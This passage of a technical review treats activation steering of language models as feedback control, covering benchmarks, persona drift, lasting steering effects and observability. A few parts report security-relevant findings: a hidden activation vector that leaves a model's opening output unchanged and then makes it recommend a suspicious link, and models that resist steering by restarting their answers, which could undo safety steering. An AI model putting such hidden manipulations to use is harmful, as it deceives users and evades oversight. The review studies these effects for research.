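|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 0.68 | 19.2% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.66 | 12.4% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 6.9% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.26 | 2.4% | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | – | – | 1.0% | 0.56 |

Setpoint-PID removes more toxicity at every λ up to 2, but its text quality collapses at λ = 2. Skifstad and colleagues conclude that simple PID is enough for mild targets and that the predictions help with extreme targets.

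The same λ doesn't produce the same amount of steering in both methods, though, because activation-LQR is designed to stop short of its setpoint. At similar levels of toxicity, the difference on Gemma disappears. Setpoint-PID reached 0.4% toxicity with a variety of 0.58, and activation-LQR reached 1.0% with 0.56. On Llama 3.2 1B the predictions seemed to help, since activation-LQR kept a variety of 0.48 at 0.8% toxicity, compared with 0.40 at 1.0% for Setpoint-PID. An operator may still prefer activation-LQR because its text deteriorates more gradually, so a slightly wrong λ does less harm.

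The truthfulness tests show a larger advantage and a clearer drawback. The models answered questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The researchers used the LQR settings that had worked best for toxicity. Each cell below gives the results for no steering, Setpoint-PID and activation-LQR, in that order.

| Model | Truthfulness score | Exam accuracy |
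|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 / 58.3 / 67.8 | 51.9% / 50.8% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 / 63.0 / 63.6 | 64.7% / 64.4% / 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 / 61.5 / 76.3 | 78.8% / 75.9% / 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3 / 78.5 / 84.7 | 82.8% / 79.2% / 75.4% |

Although activation-LQR penalises large pushes, it lowered the exam scores of both Qwen models by about seven points, roughly twice as much as Setpoint-PID did. It also made their answers much more truthful. ODESteer, another recent method in the comparison, scored 71.6 for truthfulness on the 14-billion-parameter model and lowered its exam score by less than a point.

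Offline PID Steering scored 53.3 on that model, about the same as the 53.2 without steering. Its results on the two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, are hard to use because the published table lists the same scores and margins of error for both, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake.

Live readings also slowed generation. On Llama 3 8B, speed fell from 47 tokens per second to 34 with activation-LQR and 35 with Setpoint-PID, while adding a fixed vector did not change it. Some of this slowdown may be avoidable, since the program multiplies by a full gain matrix at each layer when it could use the precomputed vector.

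### What carries over to the next token

Activation-LQR restarts at every token and keeps no record of earlier errors. Earlier text can still influence the measurement, because the new token attends to it, but the controller can't distinguish a lasting error from a brief one. CLABS uses a running average to make this distinction.

The predictions also stop at the top layer. Skifstad and colleagues leave later tokens out of the planning for simplicity, and suggest that a future version could treat the random choice of tokens as a disturbance. The controller therefore accounts for a push's effects on the layers above, but not its effects on later tokens through the cache or the text. If these effects build up over a long answer, the controller can react only once they change its reading. Answers in these tests were limited to 100 tokens for toxicity and 50 for truthfulness, so there was little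 room for such a build-up to appear.

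## Whether steering effects fade, last or build up

A language model's behaviour can change over a long conversation even when nobody steers it. If a steered model is less polite in its twentieth reply than in its first, the steering may have worn off, or the model may have drifted as it would have anyway. Studies of unsteered models help to distinguish these two causes.

### Drift without steering

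According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They suspected that the opening instructions lose influence because their share of the model's attention shrinks as the conversation grows.

Newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Programs that run such sessions periodically compact the context, replacing old text with a shorter version. Across 169 compactions, the persona score changed by an average of only −0.03, so compaction didn't reliably reset the drift. Anchoring the models to their assistant role again helped.

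Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, activations moved away from the assistant role most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. *ContextEcho* did find drift in coding, but its sessions were very long and the drift was mainly in the models' identity and tone.

Researchers disagree about whether drift eventually stops. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested models on two kinds of task. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, despite new instructions to use a chattier style and add personal anecdotes. In the other, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation.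 This divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing.

They then fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

change in divergence = a + c × (current divergence)

This is the one-number model again, with a persistence φ of 1 + c. Dongre and colleagues treat a negative slope c as evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Without reminders, the slope was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, which puts φ close to zero. But a series of unrelated random numbers also gives a slope of about −1, because an unusually high number is usually followed by a lower one. The fits therefore don't establish such a force. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which would imply swings that grow at every turn.

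The divergence could also miss some drift, because the distance between GPT-4.1 and the other model might not change if the conversation pulled both in the same direction.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared the symptoms shown in each conversation with those at its start. Four models played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling when the conversations ended. It fell fastest at first, as it would in the one-number model if the level were approaching a lower value of b.

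### What reminders do

Leins and colleagues tested three kinds of reminder: two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, the full description of the persona, and a new instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. They gave the first two kinds either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about four points from its initial value.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of later decline |
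|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, triggered by drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, triggered by drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Measuring drift to decide when to intervene gave no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. The triggered versions of the first two reminders typically fired four or five times, compared with three on the schedule. A trigger also can't fire until the drift is large enough to detect.

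Using the measurements to decide what to say worked much better. But part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the model that wrote the corrections was given the ratings for all 18 symptoms, and the same ratings determined the final result.

The experiment also shows that a single reminder can wear off quickly. The program inserted each reminder for one reply and then removed it, so the reminder could affect later replies only through the text of that reply. When the program inserted the full description on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over the others. The steep decline at the start exaggerates this contrast, but scores also fell between later reminders, so one reply in character was evidently not enough to keep the student in character.

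Dongre and colleagues reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and a judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some cases the drift resumed afterwards. They report that reminders consistently lowered the estimated steady level, but their figures show it rising from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

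### Repeated pushes that keep working

A steering vector might lose its effect when applied repeatedly, for example if the model adapted to it. Vitenko tested this by steering a small reasoning model away from doubt at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer, on 120 mostly school-level mathematics questions. He then counted how many paragraphs at each position in the answer opened with a doubt marker such as "Wait".

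| Paragraphs | No steering | Steered | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 16th to 20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect was as strong at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first. Damage to the text did not appear to build up either, since paragraphs stayed about the same length and repetition fell as the steered answers went on. Fewer steered answers reached the later paragraphs, so the last row compares somewhat different sets of questions, but a difference of 47 points is too large for that to explain.

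This result shows that new pushes keep working, but it doesn't show that old ones last. Vitenko's comparison of cached states, described in the first section, found that each push strongly changed the next token but hardly affected later ones through the cache. Only 30 of 1.9 million later tokens changed in probability by more than a factor of ten. Doubt stayed low because a new push arrived at every paragraph break.

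The count also covers only English doubt markers, so it would miss a check written in Chinese. When Vitenko steered the same model at full strength on competition problems, it switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. The persistence test used much easier questions, where this is less likely to matter.

A far longer test comes from an art installation. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, with its output fed back in as input. The model wrote up to 150 tokens at a time for as many as 8,464 steps, or roughly a million tokens in total. One of the artists had rated every paragraph of the original from calm to hurricane, and the researchers steered the new text to follow the same sequence of ratings.

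With settings chosen in advance for each level of storminess, the measured storminess had a correlation of 0.80 with the target. The correlation varied little across 81 runs, the shortest only 32 steps long, so the steering did not wear off in the longest runs. But at each step the model's context held only its last 10 to 100 passages, at most about 15,000 tokens. The test therefore shows that steering can keep working across a very long series of limited contexts, but not what happens when a model can attend to everything it has written.

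### When the behaviour holds but the writing breaks down

Belitsky and colleagues predicted that the effects of steering every token would compound. Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) as evidence that edits at every token can make a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran a test over 20 turns. They wanted to know whether a cleaner steering vector would do less damage. Even after averaging over many texts, an ordinary steering vector can still contain differences in topic or style. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), starts from the difference between the target concept's mean activation and the average of the means for all the concepts in a collection. It then computes:

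A = S_target − r × (average of S over the other concepts)

Each matrix S describes how far one concept's activations spread from the common average in each direction, and r sets how strongly to penalise directions that other concepts share. The target stands out most along the leading eigenvectors of A, and CCS keeps only the part of the original difference that lies along them.

A test of whether the filter removes unwanted content used vectors built from examples in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. Without the filter, the vector pointed largely towards those topics (cosine similarity 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46% compared with balanced data. With the filter, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

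The long-conversation tests steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, including islands and mathematics. Each method was used in 30 conversations, with replies of up to 300 tokens and the cache kept throughout. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The next table counts replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
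|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Written system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Over 20 turns, steering held the behaviour better than a system prompt did, but it made the writing worse. With contrastive activation addition, the ordinary difference of means, the model expressed the concept about as often at the end as at the start, but its fluency collapsed because it fell into repetition loops. CCS had a milder version of the same problem. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept gradually disappeared.

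The settings probably made the collapse worse. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's strength from its performance on the first reply, before much damage could accumulate. They also always took the most likely next token and didn't penalise repetition, so a model that entered a loop was unlikely to leave it. An operator who tuned the strength on whole conversations might well choose a lower one.

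Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline of the rival methods to the steered states that remained in the cache. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the repetitive replies also remained in the conversation as text. To separate the two possible causes, they would have to run the same words through the model without steering, as Berg and Kaiser did in their test of preferences.

Other experiments show damage growing separately from the intended effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English into Chinese. Strong steering in the later layers made the output increasingly repetitive, even when the models still wrote in Chinese. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steering at a fixed strength kept the model compassionate during conversations but caused heavy repetition within replies and from one reply to the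 next. That strength also came from tests on single replies.

A study can miss such damage if it checks for only one kind of repetition. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared a detector for immediate word loops with a measure of vocabulary variety. At one setting, the detector flagged 31% of the outputs, although their vocabulary was almost as varied as without steering. At another, it flagged none, but vocabulary variety fell to about a third of normal because the model kept reusing whole phrases in grammatical sentences.

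### Build-up through the text

Degenerate text can lead a model to produce more degenerate text, even without steered cache entries. Wei and colleagues gave the model sets of ten passages from their *Typhoon* runs and had it write the next passage without any intervention. A judge rated 82% of the continuations clean when all ten passages were clean, but only 28% when all ten were degenerate, with incoherent language, a lost plot or sudden assistant-style replies.

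These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the effect lasts. Suppose that the chance of a clean passage rises in a straight line with the share of clean passages among the last ten:

chance of a clean passage = 0.28 + 0.54 × (share of the last ten that are clean)

The share of clean passages then settles where both sides are equal, at 0.28/0.46, or about 61%. A bad patch would lose roughly half of its influence every seven passages, or about a thousand tokens. The judge rated 50% of passages clean in the unsteered runs of 529 steps, so the 61% estimate is somewhat optimistic but not far off. By this estimate, degeneration carried forward by the text lasts much longer than the few tokens that most steering experiments cover, but it doesn't grow without limit.

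Steering made degeneration worse but wasn't its main cause. In the same runs, 50% of passages were degenerate without steering, 44% with prompting and 65% with preset steering. Removing bad text from the context evidently matters more than steering away from it. Constant steering away from degeneration didn't help a model recover from bad context, whereas detecting degenerate passages and rewriting them raised the share of clean continuations from contaminated contexts by 15 percentage points. Combined with the longest context, 100 passages, rejecting bad candidates cut degeneration by a factor of two to three through the end of the 8,464-step runs.

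### When a model corrects itself

Steering can also lose its effect partway through an answer, even when the intervention stays the same. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain topics such as how to calculate probability, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They used directions from a sparse autoencoder and set the strength of each so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

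In McKenzie and colleagues' example, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing and sitting positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. The steering was still on, and a stray reference to optics in the second attempt suggests that it had some effect there too.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of nearly 5,000 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. The counts include only explicit restarts, so they miss responses that returned to the question without one.

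To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers identified 26 autoencoder features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't, and held these features at zero while steering. The share of responses with a restart fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of about 25%, and successful corrections fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Holding random features with similar activity at zero had no such effect. The 26 features contribute to self-correction, but most restarts still happened when they were held at zero.

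Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a model to restart its answer. The model doesn't have to detect the steering itself, although the word "resistance" suggests that it does. In a further experiment, the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic steered answer, as if the model had written it. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Continued steering therefore made a restart less likely.

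The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues examined 447 successful corrections and scored the relevance of text generated under continued steering. Text with no helpful passage before it scored 8.7, text after an on-topic passage written by an unsteered model scored 30.4, and text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because the 447 cases were chosen for having improved and the comparison passages were not.

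These corrections could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but they could also undo steering that makes it safer. The experiments used harmless topics that were plainly irrelevant to the question. A model steered towards honesty or a sad tone produces text that still answers the question, so it may be much less likely to stop and start again.

### Why the results differ

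Vitenko's results probably differ from the collapse under contrastive activation addition largely because he steered fewer tokens. He steered only 3 to 5% of tokens in his persistence test, while Xenos and colleagues steered every token the model generated. Length doesn't explain the difference, since Vitenko's answers could run to 6,144 tokens and Xenos and colleagues' 20 replies to about 6,000 in total. Steering strength doesn't explain it either, since each vector Vitenko added had the same norm as the activation it was added to, the maximum that Xenos and colleagues allowed.

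Strength still matters when steering is sparse. When Vitenko doubled the relative strength on the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 39% of answers reached the length limit, which he attributes to loops. McKenzie and colleagues found that self-correction was most common at moderate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

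The evidence on the quality of the steering direction is cleaner. Xenos and colleagues applied CCS and contrastive activation addition at the same layer, using the same code and choosing strengths from the same range. Only the vector and its selected strength differed, but 83% of replies were fluent with one method and 13% with the other. Some of the build-up that looks unavoidable may therefore come from adding irrelevant content to the model's activations thousands of times.

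A conversation also differs from a single answer because each new message can lead the model back to its earlier replies, including any repetition in them. In a mathematical solution, the problem continues to guide each step. No study here compared an answer and a conversation of equal length using the same steering vector, so the size of this difference is unknown.

The one-number model can represent several of these findings. In it, unsteered drift is a slow movement towards b, and a reminder is a brief input whose effect decays. Vitenko's results fit a model with low persistence and regular pushes, since each push takes effect almost immediately and the next arrives when it is needed.

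A model that tracks only one number can't represent a behaviour that stays level while the writing deteriorates. It needs at least two numbers with different persistence φ, the fraction of an effect that carries over from one token to the next. If the behaviour has φ = 0.8, constant steering brings it to within 1% of its final level after 21 tokens. If the damage has φ = 0.999, it reaches only about 2% of its final level in that time and takes nearly 700 tokens to get halfway. A 32-token test would therefore measure the full benefit of steering and almost none of the harm.

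The model also fails when a brief push changes the text and the text then sustains the behaviour, as in a refusal or the late formatting that Zhu and Zhu obtained with Prefix Steering. Letting b depend on what the language model has already written is one way to represent this. Suppose b is 0 while the level is below 0.5 and 1 once it is above, with φ = 0.8 as before. A single push to 0.3 fades to 0.24 and then 0.19, while a single push to 0.6 rises to 0.68, then 0.74, and continues towards 1 without further steering. The same mechanism can keep a language model in a repetition loop after the steering stops.

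The one-number model needs another addition to explain self-correction, because in that model a constant push can't suddenly lose its effect unless something else changes. Here the text changes, becoming so clearly wrong that the language model starts again. An operator who measured only the strength of the push would miss the correction, because the push is the same before and after it.

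## Whether a controller can see the behaviour it controls

A controller can correct only what its readings reveal. Engineers call a system observable if its outputs over time, together with the known inputs, determine its state. In an unobservable system, two different states can produce the same outputs indefinitely.

Suppose that steering affects two properties of a text, its sadness s and its repetitiveness r. The numbers are again for illustration:

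s(t+1) = 0.8 s(t) + 0.3 u(t)

r(t+1) = 0.99 r(t) + 0.02 u(t)

The controller measures only s, which has reached the setpoint of 1, and holds it there with a push of 2/3 at every token. The reading stays at 1 while repetitiveness, r, climbs from 0 to 0.13 after 10 tokens and 0.85 after 100. If r had started at 3, the readings would have been the same, because r has no effect on s. An operator who knew both equations and the starting values could calculate r, but the calculation would miss any repetition that arose by chance.

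A property can be observable without a sensor of its own. If repetition also made the text sadder, adding 0.1 r(t) to the first equation, two successive readings would reveal it:

r(t) = [s(t+1) − 0.8 s(t) − 0.3 u(t)] / 0.1

With readings of 1 and 1.05 and a push of 0.5, r is 1. But r can be hard to measure even though it is observable in theory, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies measurement errors by ten. An error of 0.05 in the second reading would change the estimate by 0.5.

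Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested a similar situation on a small transformer that had learned to predict sequences from two independent random processes, each with a hidden state. The correct belief about each state can be calculated after every token, which is impossible for sadness. Erramilli tried to control the first belief without changing the second. Across ten ways of estimating the first belief, those with larger estimation errors tended to have larger control errors (a rank correlation of 0.95).

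Erramilli then mixed the second belief into both the reading and the push. The squared error in the first belief still fell from 25.02 to 4.81, compared with 3.56 for a clean reading and push, so control appeared to work. But movement in the second belief roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079. Checking only the first belief would have missed this side effect.

### Reaching a state and holding it

A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. The original two equations describe a controllable system if pushes can have any size and sign. Starting from zero, a push of −17.5 followed by one of +17.4 gives a sadness of 1 and no repetitiveness. The text can't stay in that state, though, because holding sadness at 1 takes a steady push, which raises repetitiveness. The controller would need a second input, such as a penalty on repeated words, to hold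 both properties.

Some concepts barely respond to steering, and better feedback can't help a controller steer them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted the relevant probability by 0.77 for continents, but typically by less than 0.01 for concepts involving odd and even numbers. How well a concept's direction lined up with the model's output helped predict the difference.

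### What the formal results assume

The formal work on controlling language models mainly studies prompts, not steering vectors. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a user can bring a chatbot to any meaning, when the user and the model take turns adding tokens. It considers only sentences that someone could plausibly have posted on the internet, and it defines a meaning as a group of sentences that the model treats as equivalent.

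They prove a necessary condition and a sufficient one for controlling the last few tokens of the context. The necessary condition is that the model's next-token function is surjective, meaning that some input produces each possible output. The sufficient condition is that the function is bijective in one token of the context, so that each output comes from exactly one choice of that token. They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, but this conclusion depends on a postulate that the model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively bijective. They acknowledge that testing such a property exhaustively is impossible in practice.

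Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, drop the restriction to meaningful sentences. They define the reachable set as all the outputs that some prompt can produce when placed before a fixed text. They prove a limit on this set for a single self-attention layer. The fixed text also contributes to the output, and part of its contribution may point away from the desired result. If that part is longer than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. The factor γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors.

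They also searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely one to come next. On 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts, they found such a prompt for the true next token over 97% of the time with each of three models. When they drew target tokens evenly from Falcon-7B's whole likelihood ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time. The true figures may be higher, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. But the experiment tested control of only one token at a time, so it doesn't show whether a prompt can keep a whole story sad.

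Liu, Soatto and colleagues study observability in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024). Their first theorem assumes that the model is deterministic and that its state consists only of the last C tokens. Every new token is then both an output and part of the state, so anyone who has seen C generated tokens knows the full state. Their second theorem shows that the generated tokens may not reveal the full state if the model feeds continuous vectors back into itself instead of words.

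A controller may be unable to infer a model's internal state from its output if the model has a hidden system prompt. Liu and colleagues tried 100 possible one-token system prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of output. As many as 35% of the internal trajectories produced identical text on GPT-2, and 20% on LLaMA-2-7B. They also constructed a hidden vector that left the start of LLaMA-2-7B's answer unchanged and then made the model recommend a suspicious link.

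Steering violates the first theorem's assumption too, because the words alone no longer determine the cache. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, models with the same text but different caches made different choices. A user who sees only the text therefore can't recover the state of a steered model. The operator can recover it by recording every push or reading the activations directly, but must still work out how these numbers relate to the behaviour.

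### The projection, the text and the behaviour

A controller for sadness could measure the projection of an activation, which is available before the model has chosen the next word. It could instead use a classifier to score the text, which takes longer and needs enough words to judge. The operator usually cares about how the text affects a reader, which neither measurement fully captures.

The projection, the classifier score and the reader's response can differ. A factual report about a flood may score high on the first two because it mentions deaths and ruined homes, yet leave the reader unmoved. A restrained farewell letter may score low on both and still be very sad.

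### When steering contaminates the reading

Steering creates its own measurement problem because the push raises the projection that the sensor reads. If the reading is 2 and the setpoint is 5, a push of 3 along a unit vector v brings the projection to 5, whether the next word is "grave" or "timetable". A sensor placed after the push would therefore show that the setpoint had been reached, regardless of the push's effect on the text. Rescaling the activation afterwards changes the size of the increase but doesn't solve the problem.

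*RAPTOR* (2026) steers with vectors taken from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. It reports near-perfect control of the probes' readings. This is weak evidence about the text, because the program pushes activations along the same direction that the probe measures and can increase the strength as needed. Median strengths ranged from about 4 to 12, but some settings needed up to 249. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which a language model judged the sentiment of the text.

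Measuring at a higher layer doesn't necessarily help, since the residual stream carries the push upwards. A sensor there can also fail to detect steering that works. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained a vector for one layer at a time, then tracked how each vector changed the activations at higher layers.

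In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change that steering caused at the next layer was similar for every token, with a cosine similarity to the average change of at least 0.8. The change varied more between tokens at higher layers, although the similarity stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the top. But it soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those higher layers. A controller that used one of those vectors as its sensor would have detected almost nothing, even though steering at many of the lower layers improved the model's accuracy. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors may behave differently.

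### Reading before the push or along another direction

The easiest way to avoid contamination is to measure before pushing, as Eshraghi and colleagues do. Earlier pushes can't affect the reading through the cache, so it is identical to what an unsteered copy of the model would give at that layer for the same words. If a program steers at several layers, this holds only for the lowest one.

Such a reading describes only the text so far, so it misses any steering that remains in the cache at higher layers.

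Alternatively, the controller can push along v but measure along another direction, w. If both have length one, a push of α changes the reading by α times the cosine of the angle between them. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the directions that best detect and best control hallucination are about 83° apart. At that angle, a push of 30 adds only 3.7 to the reading. The controller can subtract this amount if it measures at the same layer where it pushes. But for output format, the same paper reports an angle close to 0°, so using two directions would not help.

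A controller may also detect and steer a concept better if it uses a different direction for each. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three concepts on three models, and the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered it. A wider search across layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases for truthfulness and sentiment.

Probes may rely partly on directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Steering improved substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A controller could use the unrestricted probe as its sensor and push along the restricted one. Its designers would still need evidence that the push changes the behaviour the sensor detects. If it doesn't,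 the controller would keep correcting an error it can't reduce.

### Reading the finished text without steering

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, measured the finished text instead. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards a chosen tense or aspect, the grammatical feature that distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving". They then ran the output through the same model without steering and applied their probes. This second run excludes the steering and any cache entries it altered, so steering can affect the measurement only through the words.

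The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, with F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense without degenerate text 94% of the time on Llama and 96% on Qwen. For aspect, the rates were 66% on Llama and 51% on Qwen. When examples in the prompt called for a different form, success rates ranged from 18% to 73%.

Re-reading the output without steering still reveals only what the probe measures. In one example, Llama was asked for a sentence and described a sunset over the ocean, but when steered towards the present tense it introduced itself as a 25-year-old vegetarian. The tense was right, but the subject had changed. Klerings and colleagues found such shifts by comparing the meaning of steered and unsteered outputs, since none of their four main measures captured them. Their probes and steering vectors also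 came from the same kind of labelled sentences, so the two could share flaws that re-reading without steering wouldn't expose.

This method suits evaluation better than token-by-token control. Its probes combine the activations of a whole sentence, so they give a result only after the sentence is finished. A controller could run an unsteered copy alongside the steered model to get readings sooner, but this would roughly double the computation.

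### When the same push has different effects

Adding αv changes the projection by the same amount for every input, but the effect on behaviour varies. Earlier studies found that a vector that works on average can have little effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why some behaviours can be steered more reliably than others.

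Braun tested steering on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were clearly separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

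An operator can check both properties before using a vector, which would help to rule out unsuitable behaviours, but these checks can't guarantee the response to a particular input. If a push towards honesty makes one answer less honest, a sensor placed after the push will still show an improvement. A sensor placed before the push may show a growing error, but the controller will then push harder in the wrong direction.

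The effect also depends on the task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles and had language models judge the resulting text in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. On both 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, steering worked well for bullet points and formal tone but poorly for rhyme and screenplay format. Many effects changed when the task shifted from general questions to summaries and emails. For example, second-person narration transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger.

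Steering with the same direction and strength can have different effects depending on when it is applied. Klerings and colleagues had Llama repeat "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense. Steering just before the verb produced "It was snowing", steering on the verb's first token changed nothing, and continued steering produced "It was a day". They examined only a few sentences this closely.

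### Why an imperfect reading can still help

A thermostat that reads two degrees too high can still keep a room at a steady temperature, and the owner can correct for the error by raising the setpoint two degrees. Similarly, the projection only has to rise and fall with sadness often enough to improve the controller's decisions.

The tests of CLABS support this defence, because CLABS outperformed random steering at equal budgets when classifiers scored only the text. If the projection carried no information about the behaviour, using it to choose tokens should have worked no better than choosing them at random. However, the limits on the projection may explain part of the advantage.

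The scoring is more independent of how the vectors were built for toxicity than for emotion. Eshraghi and colleagues built the fear and sadness vectors from texts to which an emotion classifier gave a probability above 0.9, then used the same classifier to score the results. The vectors may therefore have picked up some of that classifier's quirks. For toxicity, they chose the texts using the dataset's existing scores and scored the results with a separate classifier.

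The most accurate reading doesn't always give the best control. In Erramilli's experiment, a probe of the transformer's activations sometimes led to slightly better control than the mathematically correct belief did. Erramilli's explanation is that the push acts on the belief encoded in the transformer, which the probe can match more closely.

### The cost and delay of judging the text

A language model that judges the text can detect problems that a projection misses, such as a change of subject. But a projection adds negligible computation, whereas a judge the same size as the generator would at least double the total, because reading a token takes about as much computation as producing one. If the judge reread the last 100 tokens after every new one, it would need about 100 times as much computation as the generator.

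The operator can save computation by judging complete passages, but this delays the judgement. If it arrives 50 tokens after a push, and the persistence is 0.8, almost nothing remains of the push by then and it is too late to correct it. With a persistence of 0.999, about 95% of the push remains, so the operator can still correct it.

Judges are therefore better suited to slow changes, such as growing repetition or a persona that fades over a conversation, while projections can guide decisions about individual tokens. An operator could use both, with the projection to control each push and a judge run on the text every few hundred tokens. If the projection was on target but the judge rated the story too cheerful, the operator could raise the setpoint. If the judge rated the story sad but repetitive, raising the setpoint would probably make the repetition worse, and the operator would need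 to weaken the steering or change its direction.

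## When feedback is stable and when it overshoots

A controller with an accurate reading can still do harm if it reacts too strongly. It pushes the text past the setpoint, measures an error in the opposite direction and overcorrects again. Eshraghi and colleagues used the one-number model to find which CLABS settings prevent this. PID Steering can overshoot in much the same way, but from layer to layer rather than from token to token as in a token loop.

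### The equations of the loop

In symbols, the CLABS rule for each token is:

e(t) = s* − s(t)

ē(t) = (1 − β) ē(t−1) + β e(t)

p(t) = p₀ + κ_p e(t) + κ_i ē(t)

Here s* is the setpoint, κ_p and κ_i are the proportional and integral gains, and β is the weight of the newest error in the running average. The constant p₀ is the part of the probability that doesn't depend on the readings.

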